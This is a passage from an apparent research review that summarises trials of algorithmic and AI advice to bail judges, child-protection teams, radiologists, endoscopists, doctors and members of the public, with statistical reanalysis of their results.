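Researchers could compare these kinds of explanation without inventing false reasons by taking all of the recommendations from one set of business rules. One group would see only the recommendation, a second would also see the rule behind it, and a third would see a feature attribution instead of the rule. The attribution is possible because some after-the-fact methods work on any kind of model, including a rule-based one. If the system could estimate its certainty, a fourth group could see a confidence level.

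The wrong recommendations should include incorrect facts, missing exceptions and misread legal terms, because visible rules probably help with some of these more than others. The researchers should report accuracy separately for right advice and for each kind of wrong advice. If visible rules had as large an advantage as they did in the immigration experiment, about 100 people per group would probably be enough to detect it in the total scores.

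An agency choosing between two real systems would need a second test, in which each system made its own mistakes. Readable rules might help officials catch more errors, but a machine learning system that made far fewer errors could still lead to more correct decisions.

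## Trials in courts and child protection

Researchers can grade every decision in an experiment if they write the cases themselves. Officials' decisions in real cases are harder to grade because the right answer often depends on what happens later, and the decision itself can prevent anyone from finding out. Researchers have worked around this problem in randomized trials at two public agencies. A risk score for arrested people in Wisconsin did not measurably improve a judge's bail decisions, while a risk score for families reported to child protection in Colorado seems to have helped workers keep children safer.

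### Mistakes that nobody can see

Suppose a judge releases 75 of 100 defendants and detains the other 25. If 20 of the released defendants commit new crimes, the judge was right about 55 people and wrong about 20. But nobody can observe what the detained defendants would have done if released, so nobody knows how many of the 25 detentions were mistakes. The judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 55 to 80 percent.

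Researchers cannot observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which they call the selective labels problem. Leaving out the detained defendants does not solve it, because a judge who released only the five safest people would then have a perfect record.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that researchers can still measure the effect of advice if they randomly choose which cases come with it. Their example is a randomized experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between a signature bond and cash bail for arrested people awaiting trial. A signature bond requires only a signed promise to return to court. Cash bail requires a deposit, and people who cannot pay it stay in jail. A decision counts as correct if the judge requires cash bail from someone who would commit a new crime if released on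 a signature bond, or gives a signature bond to someone who would not.

The table shows what happened with and without a risk score. The counts come from an earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020).

| Decision and result | Judge alone (943 cases) | Judge with score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime (right) | 52.39% | 53.06% |
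| Signature bond, new crime (wrong) | 22.38% | 21.31% |
| Cash bail (unknown) | 25.24% | 25.63% |

Let *s* be the percentage of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Nobody knows *s*, but it should be about the same in both groups because chance formed them. Without the score, the judge gave signature bonds to 52.39 of these *s* people, and so demanded unnecessary bail from the remaining *s* − 52.39. Adding the visible mistakes gives the total error rate:

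judge alone: (*s* − 52.39) + 22.38 = *s* − 30.01

judge with score: (*s* − 53.06) + 21.31 = *s* − 31.75

The score therefore lowered the error rate by 1.74 percentage points, whatever the value of *s*. This assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. The assumption would fail if, for example, the judge told people their scores and this changed how they behaved.

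The algorithm never set bail by itself in the trial, but researchers can calculate what it would have recommended in every case. The next table compares those recommendations with the decisions of the judge alone, using figures from the article's preprint (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| Judge alone | Algorithm | Share of cases | Who was right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | Same decision |
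| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | The outcome shows |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | Unknown |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | Same decision |

The comparison is uncertain only for the third row, so the researchers can calculate a best and a worst case for the algorithm. At best, it would have spared everyone in that row unnecessary bail, but it would also have required cash from everyone in the second row. If more than 46 percent of the people in the second row committed no new crime, the algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. Among everyone who got a signature bond from the judge alone, 70 percent committed no new crime.

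### A bail judge in Wisconsin

Dane County tested the Public Safety Assessment, a risk assessment tool that dozens of American jurisdictions use. It combines nine factors, mostly from a person's criminal history, into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime. It also flags people with a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula turns these results into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even.

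*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes the hearings, in which a judicial officer called a commissioner dealt with 20 to 40 people in an afternoon, spending three to seven minutes on each. The commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and heard from a prosecutor and a public defender. At one hearing that PBS Wisconsin reported, the prosecution wanted $300 in bail and the defence wanted a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the score, which favoured the signature bond.

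The accuracy analysis covers one judge's decisions on 1,891 first arrests. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases without seeing it and in 75.5 percent after seeing it, so the printout had some influence. But it did not significantly change the judge's error rate, either overall or among white, non-white, male or female arrestees. The rates of unnecessary bail and of new crimes on signature bonds did not change significantly either.

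Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise, but a simple calculation from the counts above gives a 95 percent confidence interval from a 9.0-point fall in the error rate to a 5.5-point rise. Their own estimates adjust for differences between arrestees and use slightly updated outcomes, so their intervals may be narrower. The simple interval includes a gain as large as the 8.7 points that business rules brought in the immigration experiment.

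Imai and colleagues found some signs that the score made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high scores. Without the score, 79 percent of women and 74 percent of men got signature bonds, compared with 84 percent of women and 72 percent of men with it. The effect on racial differences was small.

The accuracy analysis uses only about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results. The printout moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, for example, 45 percent got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58 percent when the commissioner did not. But 28 percent of all people whose commissioner saw the scores committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent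 of those whose commissioner did not. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

The algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary bail much more often than the judge. Its total error rate for new crimes was significantly higher than the judge's only among non-white arrestees. In the preprint, its error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's when the outcome was missed court dates or violent crimes.

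Whether the judge or the algorithm is better also depends on how bad each kind of error is. The judge alone was clearly better if one unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one new crime by a defendant released on a signature bond. At lower ratios, the data do not show which was better, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama3, a language model much weaker than current ones, and it also recommended unnecessary bail far more often than the judge.

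### Child protection teams in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate and select about 30 percent. The trial included 4,681 children in 2,832 reports between November 2020 and March 2022. Grimon and Mills randomly assigned each household to a group in which the team could see a risk score or one in which it could not, and households that were reported again stayed in the same group.

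The score ran from 1 to 20 and represented the predicted probability that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant below 0.5 percent, a score of 15 meant 14 percent and a score of 20 meant 48 percent. The model used several hundred facts, mostly about the family's past contact with child protection. It did not use race or the new allegation.

A team first heard the full allegation read aloud. One member, usually the supervisor, then looked up each child's score. The screen displayed the highest score in the household most prominently. The software did not explain the score or recommend a decision. Workers did not have to consult it, but their notes show that they did in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

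As with detention, nobody can see what would have happened to an investigated child without the investigation. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by comparing later hospital visits for all the children in each group, whether or not the agency had investigated, rather than marking individual decisions as right or wrong. Their main measure was an index of six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, drug exposure and emergencies that better care might have prevented.

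The table gives the main results, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The harm index is in standard deviations (SD), and lower values are better.

| Measure | Effect of access to the score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index | −0.050 SD | −0.099 to −0.001 |
| Injury admissions per child | −0.034, from 0.166 | −0.071 to 0.003 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index | −0.88 percentage points, from 1.5% | −1.49 to −0.27 |

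Injury admissions fell by 21 percent, but the interval runs from a fall of 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent. The other five kinds of visit also fell, by 12 to 44 percent, though none of these changes was significant at the usual 5 percent level.

The evidence for less harm is encouraging but not overwhelming. Grimon and Mills had specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how they would combine them. A simple count of visits in any of the six categories fell by 13 percent, with a *p* value of 0.10. The reduction in the most extreme cases is statistically much clearer, but the researchers had not planned that test in advance. Scores were temporarily unavailable for 11 percent of children in the score group when workers tried to look them up. Reassuringly, these children's outcomes were similar to those of the group without scores.

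### Which families the workers investigated

Access to the score did not change how many families the teams investigated. More surprisingly, it did not make the teams more likely to investigate children with high scores. The gains seem to have come from the teams choosing different families to investigate at every level of the score.

The evidence for this comes from children whom the teams decided not to investigate. Families were assigned to the two groups at random, so the potential for harm was the same in both at the start. If uninvestigated children in the score group later suffer less harm, the teams must have become better at recognising who was safe. The harm index for uninvestigated children was 0.060 SD lower in the score group than in the other group, with an interval from −0.125 to 0.005.

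Investigators also found injuries more often among the children they visited when the team had a score. The rate was 6.0 percent without a score and about 5.1 percentage points higher with one (interval 1.0 to 9.2). The investigators did not see the score, so it probably did not influence how hard they looked.

The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases. The table compares the effect on the harm index in complicated and other cases, using three signs of complexity.

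| Sign of complexity | Effect if present | Effect if absent | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes mention uncertainty | −0.096 | 0.001 | −0.097 (−0.193 to −0.001) |
| Discussion of 15 minutes or more | −0.106 | −0.008 | −0.098 (−0.202 to 0.006) |
| Recent hospital visit | −0.315 | −0.001 | −0.314 (−0.559 to −0.069) |

When teams did not see the score, Black children with below-median scores were about 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with below-median scores. When teams saw the score, the rates were similar. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain. Harm also fell more among Black, Hispanic and low-income children and among girls than among other children, though these differences were not statistically significant.

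### Would the score have done better alone?

State law did not allow the agency to let the score alone decide, so Grimon and Mills simulated it. They took the children whose workers had not seen the scores, ranked them by score, and assumed the agency would investigate the top 30 percent. Where the simulated decision matched the workers' decision, they used the child's actual outcome. Where only the workers had chosen to investigate, they assumed the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. Where only the algorithm would have selected the child for investigation, they subtracted a hypothetical benefit of investigation from the child's actual harm, testing a range of values for that benefit.

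Workers with the score did better than this simulated algorithm for any benefit below 1 SD, but the difference was not statistically significant. For larger benefits the two did about equally well. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm complement each other, since workers with the score also did better than workers without it. The simulation favored the algorithm, because some of the children it skipped would probably have suffered without a visit. Still, the result only suggests synergy. The algorithm also ignores the new allegation, and software that could read the allegation might do better.

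The simulation also shows that, at the same overall rate of investigation, the algorithm alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than workers did. Average harm does not measure this drawback of automation.

In a second exercise, the researchers considered a rule that would force workers to investigate the children with the highest scores. Among children who scored 20 but whom workers did not investigate, average harm was almost 0.6 SD above the norm when workers could not see the score, and only 0.1 SD above it when they could. Such a rule might have helped workers who could not see the score, but those who could had already found most of the children in danger.

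### Why the results might differ

The two trials differed in so many ways that no comparison between them can isolate a cause.

| | Wisconsin | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Signature bond or cash bail | Investigate or not |
| Who decided | One judge | Teams of about five |
| What they saw | Two scores, a flag and a recommendation | A score from 1 to 20 |
| Facts behind the score | Nine | Several hundred |
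| Main outcome | New crime on a signature bond | Hospital visits |

Danser and colleagues suspect that the Wisconsin score was a weak predictor. People with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. The Colorado model predicted better. When one child in a pair later entered foster care and the other did not, the model gave the first child the higher risk score 76 percent of the time. Its scores also predicted hospital visits. But better prediction alone cannot explain the gain, because the Colorado workers did not investigate more children with high scores.

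The officials' existing knowledge may matter as much. In Wisconsin, prosecutors searched each person's criminal history and wrote their own summary. According to Greiner and colleagues, the district attorney and an assistant were frustrated that this search duplicated the one behind the score and was sometimes less thorough. The printout repeated much of what the judge would hear anyway. Colorado workers could also look up nearly everything in their score, so by the definition of information overlap it told them little new. However, looking up a long family history takes time, and a single number may have left them more time to think about the new allegation, which the model did not use.

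The teams' notes provide some support for this idea. When teams had the score, mentions of custody and siblings rose by 4.1 percentage points, though this effect was not quite significant. Words that place events in time, such as "prior" and "new", rose by 4.3 points. If this explanation is right, the novelty premise should cover help with finding and using facts, as well as new facts themselves. The explanation would also account for why the score helped most in complicated cases. But Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted workers to think about family history.

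What the software displayed may also have mattered, since the Wisconsin judge saw a recommendation and the Colorado teams did not. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 percent. The underlying predictions had not changed, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, so a recommendation can influence judges without giving them any new information about the defendant. A score alone leaves officials to work out what it means for the case, which may suit those who have important information that the software lacks.

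The choice of outcome explains part of the Wisconsin result. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would behave differently depending on which kind of bond they got. If so, even perfect advice could hardly have reduced crime. But this cannot explain why the judge's accuracy did not improve, because the accuracy analysis is based only on what each person would do on a signature bond. By that measure, cash bail is correct for someone who would commit a crime either way, even though it does not prevent the crime.

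Chance may also account for some of the difference. The Wisconsin trial could have missed a useful gain in accuracy, and the Colorado trial's main result was barely statistically significant.

### Judges who override the algorithm

The Wisconsin analysis covers one judge, so it cannot show how much judges differ. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. All the judges saw an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain. They overrode the recommendation in 18 percent of all cases and in 54 percent of those in which it advised detention.

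The study is observational, so the advice was not randomized, and the researchers could not see how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to defendants almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, which shows how often such defendants misbehave when released. For example, if judges who release 80 percent of a low-risk group see misconduct in 14 percent of those they release, and judges who release 90 percent see it in 15 percent, the trend suggests 16 percent if everyone were released. Without such reasoning, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from zero to 98 percent, depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants.

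The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. This tests who predicts better, because a judge who ranked defendants as the algorithm did but preferred to release more of them would score the same as the algorithm. On average, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

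Better and weaker judges used the facts in the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but they had no more experience.

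These results differ from those in Wisconsin, where the algorithm alone recommended unnecessary bail more often than the judge demanded it. The Wisconsin algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge alone demanded it in 25 percent, so some of its unnecessary bail came from a stricter threshold rather than worse predictions. The city had also built its algorithm from local data, while Dane County used a national one.

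The study by Angelova and colleagues provides evidence about synergy but not augmentation, because every judge had the algorithm's advice. Most judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, but they may still have done better than they would have without advice.

### When departing from the score is not a mistake

Officials may also override a score because they have aims it leaves out. If so, researchers who count every harmful override as a failure of judgment are evaluating only part of the officials' job.

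Under Wisconsin law, a commissioner must consider the seriousness of the charge and the possible penalty, among other things, and may set bail only as high as necessary to make the person return to court. Other conditions can protect the public. In practice, commissioners focused mainly on whether the person would appear at the next hearing. The main results of the accuracy analysis instead use new crimes to determine whether those decisions were correct. If a commissioner gave a signature bond to someone likely to return to court but also likely to shoplift, the decision might have followed the law and still be counted as an error. It could be counted as correct in a study that used the law as its standard, as the immigration experiment did.

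The objection is stronger for sentencing than for bail, as Angelova and colleagues point out in discussing research by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. Sentencing judges may weigh several aims, while a risk score usually covers only some of them. For example, a judge might give a young offender a shorter sentence because youth reduces blame, even if young offenders are more likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac's evidence is also observational. Grimon and Mills list it among studies that measure effects only around a cutoff in the score, so it may provide little information about defendants far from that cutoff.

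This defence is weaker for bail judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, because the law there allows them to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. The results were similar when the researchers counted only one type of misconduct, gave more weight to more harmful types, or looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and charges. A judge might still look unskilled because of a hidden preference for some group of defendants, but the law forbids acting on such a preference.

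Some judges appear to have other aims. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. This was probably because releasing someone against the algorithm's advice had become politically riskier, not because the judges had become better at recognising good advice for a few weeks.

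In Colorado, by contrast, workers sometimes had to ignore the score to do their job properly. They had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history and a low score. They could not investigate a family with a high score if the new allegation did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. They also had to decide which children a visit would help, while the score predicted only which children were in danger. Within the previous year, the agency had already investigated 30 percent of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have achieved little.

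Not every departure from a score is reasonable, since an official can cite another aim to excuse a bad guess. Agencies can test such claims by having officials record their reasons before the outcome is known, then measuring whether the stated aim was achieved. For instance, if a judge releases defendants against a tool's advice because they are in treatment for addiction, researchers can check whether those defendants do better than others with the same score.

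## Trials in medicine, from image reading to language models

Mistakes are easier to measure in medicine than in the courts, because a cancer that a radiologist overlooks often causes symptoms later, and researchers can count these cases. Software that marks suspicious spots on images has produced clear gains in randomized trials. The benefits of language models that advise on diagnosis and treatment have been smaller and harder to confirm.

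### Early software for mammograms

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, which screening programmes use to look for cancer in women without symptoms. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration first approved computer-aided detection, which is software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, public health insurance covered the software by 2002, and American clinics used it for 74 percent of mammograms in 2008.

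Fenton and colleagues, who studied community clinics between 1998 and 2002, reported in 2007 that radiologists read mammograms less accurately overall when they used computer-aided detection software. The study was observational, so other differences between mammograms read with and without the software may have contributed. A follow-up in 2011 found that radiologists with the software recalled more women for further tests but did not find a larger share of the cancers. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) acknowledged the debate over whether the software worked in practice, but still expected it to become increasingly important.

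False alarms matter so much in screening because cancer is rare. If 7 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a radiologist who recalls an additional 1% of healthy women adds about 10 false alarms per 1,000 women screened, more than the number of cancers.

### The Swedish screening trial

Newer software has done much better. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with the AI system Transpara. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises the earlier ones.

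An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result but before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists cleared.

| Measure | Standard screening | Screening with AI |
|---|---|---|
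| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled (first 80,033 participants) | 2.0% | 2.2% |

Radiologists with AI found 29 percent more cancers (95 percent confidence interval, 9 to 51 percent) and did 44 percent fewer readings. The trial found no statistically clear difference in interval cancers, with a confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had set out to show only that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by 20 percent or more, and the result met that standard.

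The overall share of correct decisions would not have shown the improvement. If false alarms and interval cancers count as errors, both groups were right about 98.3 percent of the time, because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer.

Sensitivity can also overstate the benefit of AI. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Radiologists with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Even if both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78 percent.

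Finding these cancers early may make them easier to treat, but some might never have caused harm and would then be treated unnecessarily. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Fewer interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48), which is somewhat reassuring, but Gommers and colleagues report these counts without a statistical test.

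### Advice and sorting

MASAI tested software that both advised radiologists and determined how many of them read each mammogram. The software marked suspicious findings and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read mammograms with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

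The workload fell because of the sorting. Having one reader instead of two halves the work on a mammogram, so a 44 percent reduction means about 88 percent of mammograms had a single reader.

The cause of the additional cancer detections is harder to identify. Removing the second reader cannot by itself reveal a cancer that two readers would have missed, so the advice probably explains most of the increase. But sorting may also have helped indirectly, because radiologists may look harder at a mammogram from a high-risk group, or read better when they have fewer to read. The trial had no group with sorting but no marks, or with marks and two readers for everyone, so we cannot tell from the results how much each contributed.

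Sorting also has the drawback that cancers with low scores get only one reader. In the comparison of software versions, the one used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1 percent of cancers detected at screening. A newer version gave it to 93.5 percent, so it would leave fewer of these cancers to a single reader. Both versions gave the top score to about 45 percent of mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer. Some of those cancers might have been visible, but a high score does not prove that a radiologist could have recognised them.

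In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Cases with a high enough AI risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this worked better than conventional reading. The procedure resembles the one that Berger and colleagues tested, in which a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settles disagreements.

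MASAI is therefore strong evidence that a screening programme can use AI to find more cancers with fewer readings. It is weaker evidence about how advice affects a single decision-maker, and it cannot show synergy because it did not measure the software's performance alone.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Colonoscopy trials test advice more directly. A doctor passes a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, while software marks possible ones on the live video. The software does not sort the patients, so any improvement comes from the marks. Sánchez describes two randomized trials. In one, with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 percent of patients with the software and 40.4 percent without it. In the other, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1 and 20.3 percent. The gain in the first trial was mainly in adenomas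 smaller than 10 millimetres. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

Doctors who get used to the AI's marks may become worse at finding adenomas without them. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined this at Polish centres that had introduced AI, where experienced doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before its introduction with those done without it several months after it had become routine (Hospital + Healthcare, *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?*, 2025).

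The detection rate in these colonoscopies fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The rate fell at every centre, though by very different amounts.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so another change at the same time could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the introduction of AI (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier.

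The patients may have differed too. The Hospitalist reports that 648 of the later colonoscopies took place without AI, which leaves 734 with it. Nobody randomly assigned patients to these two groups. If doctors tended to use AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the rest would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed.

The published figures also suggest that the decline was mostly in less serious growths, and that doctors did not miss more of the advanced adenomas, which are the most worrying. Among patients with at least one adenoma, the average number of advanced ones rose from 0.22 to 0.28. Multiplying these averages by the detection rates gives about 6 advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies both before and after, though this is a rough estimate from rounded figures.

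A loss of skill could still make a trial overstate the benefit of AI. Suppose doctors originally find adenomas in 28 percent of patients. After a year of using AI, they find them in 36 percent with it and 22 percent without it. A trial at that point would measure a gain of 14 percentage points, but the detection rate would be only 8 points higher than before AI arrived. The other 6 points would come from the doctors' lost skill. Wang and Baiocchi's staggered design avoids this error because it keeps a group of doctors who have never used the software.

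### Doctors with GPT-4

Advice from a language model about a whole case is harder to check than a mark on an image, which the reader can check by looking at the spot. The doctor may also have to describe the case to the model first. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether doctors reasoned better with OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023.

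The researchers randomly assigned 50 American doctors to use either their usual reference works and websites alone or those resources plus GPT-4. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the most likely diagnosis and the next steps. Specialists graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

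Doctors' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gain was 2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent and, after adjustment, scored 16 points higher than doctors without it. This 16-point estimate is less precise, with an interval from 2 to 30, because it comes from only three attempts at each of the six cases.

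All 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had consulted the model, but Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of their requests may explain much of the gap. The researchers tested GPT-4 alone with a carefully developed prompt and gave it the whole case. The doctors received no training in writing prompts, and before the trial 16 of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had never used the chatbot or had used it less than once a month.

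Doctors could also have received good answers and rejected them, which would be under-reliance. The published scores are not enough to tell whether this happened or whether GPT-4 gave poor answers because doctors left out details. Doctors would need help with judging advice in the first case and with asking questions in the second.

The grading may have favoured GPT-4 as well. Most of the points were for written reasoning, so a model that lists every relevant finding could score higher than a doctor who reached the same diagnosis but wrote less. Doctors with GPT-4 were somewhat more likely to name the right final diagnosis, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

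### Members of the public with chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a larger experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues, did examine where the exchange between person and model failed. It asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario, name the conditions they considered relevant, and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

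The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any method they would normally use at home, usually an internet search or their own knowledge. The table shows how the models performed when given the full scenario, and how often they mentioned a relevant condition when talking to participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one to participants | Chose the right action alone |
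|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants with a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. For example, if participants with a model named one a third of the time, the control group would do so about 47 percent of the time. All groups chose the right action about equally often, 43 percent of the time on average, and tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

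Information was lost at two points. First, many participants did not describe their symptoms fully. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and the participant added to it later in only 7 of those. This probably explains much of the drop from about 95 percent to about 69 percent in how often the models mentioned a relevant condition. Second, about half of the participants whose conversation mentioned a relevant condition did not include one in their answer.

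Participants were only slightly better at selecting relevant conditions than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions. The models gave an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of these were relevant, compared with 39 percent of the conditions that participants then listed.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told it was an emergency and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

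Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the participants. The simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results were only weakly related to real users' results in the same scenarios. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss the problem.

### Automatic alerts in Nairobi

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians could get advice without asking for it. A system called AI Consult used GPT-4o to read each patient's record in the background as the clinician filled it in. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell meant there was advice the clinician could open. A red alert appeared on the screen, and the clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing but could reject it. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who treat patients independently after three years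 of study and a one-year internship.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had AI Consult with 49 who did not, over 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned the clinicians within each clinic to the two groups. A panel of 108 doctors then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

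The table shows how much less often the panel found errors in the AI group.

| Type of error | First month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that, in the main period, diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent.

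The first-month reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could be due to chance. Many clinicians were ignoring the red alerts then, and the software was sometimes too slow to show them in time. Penda made the system faster, appointed colleagues as coaches, and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40 percent to 20 percent in the AI group. In the other group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them, the share stayed at about 40 percent.

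Coaching made the alerts more effective, but it also complicates the comparison. Clinicians in the AI group received both the software and feedback on their performance, and the feedback alone might have improved their work. The main result therefore measures the combined effect of the AI and the campaign to get clinicians to use it.

Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. In the AI group, the share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record produced a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent, while it hardly changed in the other group. This is the opposite of the loss of skill that Budzyń and colleagues suspected. But they may partly have learned what to write in the record to avoid an alert, and the study did not test how clinicians performed after losing access to the software.

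The results also call for caution because OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The doctors on the panel also judged care from written records, and they often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. After eight days, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they did not feel better.

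### The trial that measured patients' health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomized trial at Penda. The trial followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers from April to July 2025. About half of the officers had AI Consult, still running on GPT-4o, and this time they had no extra incentives to use it. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

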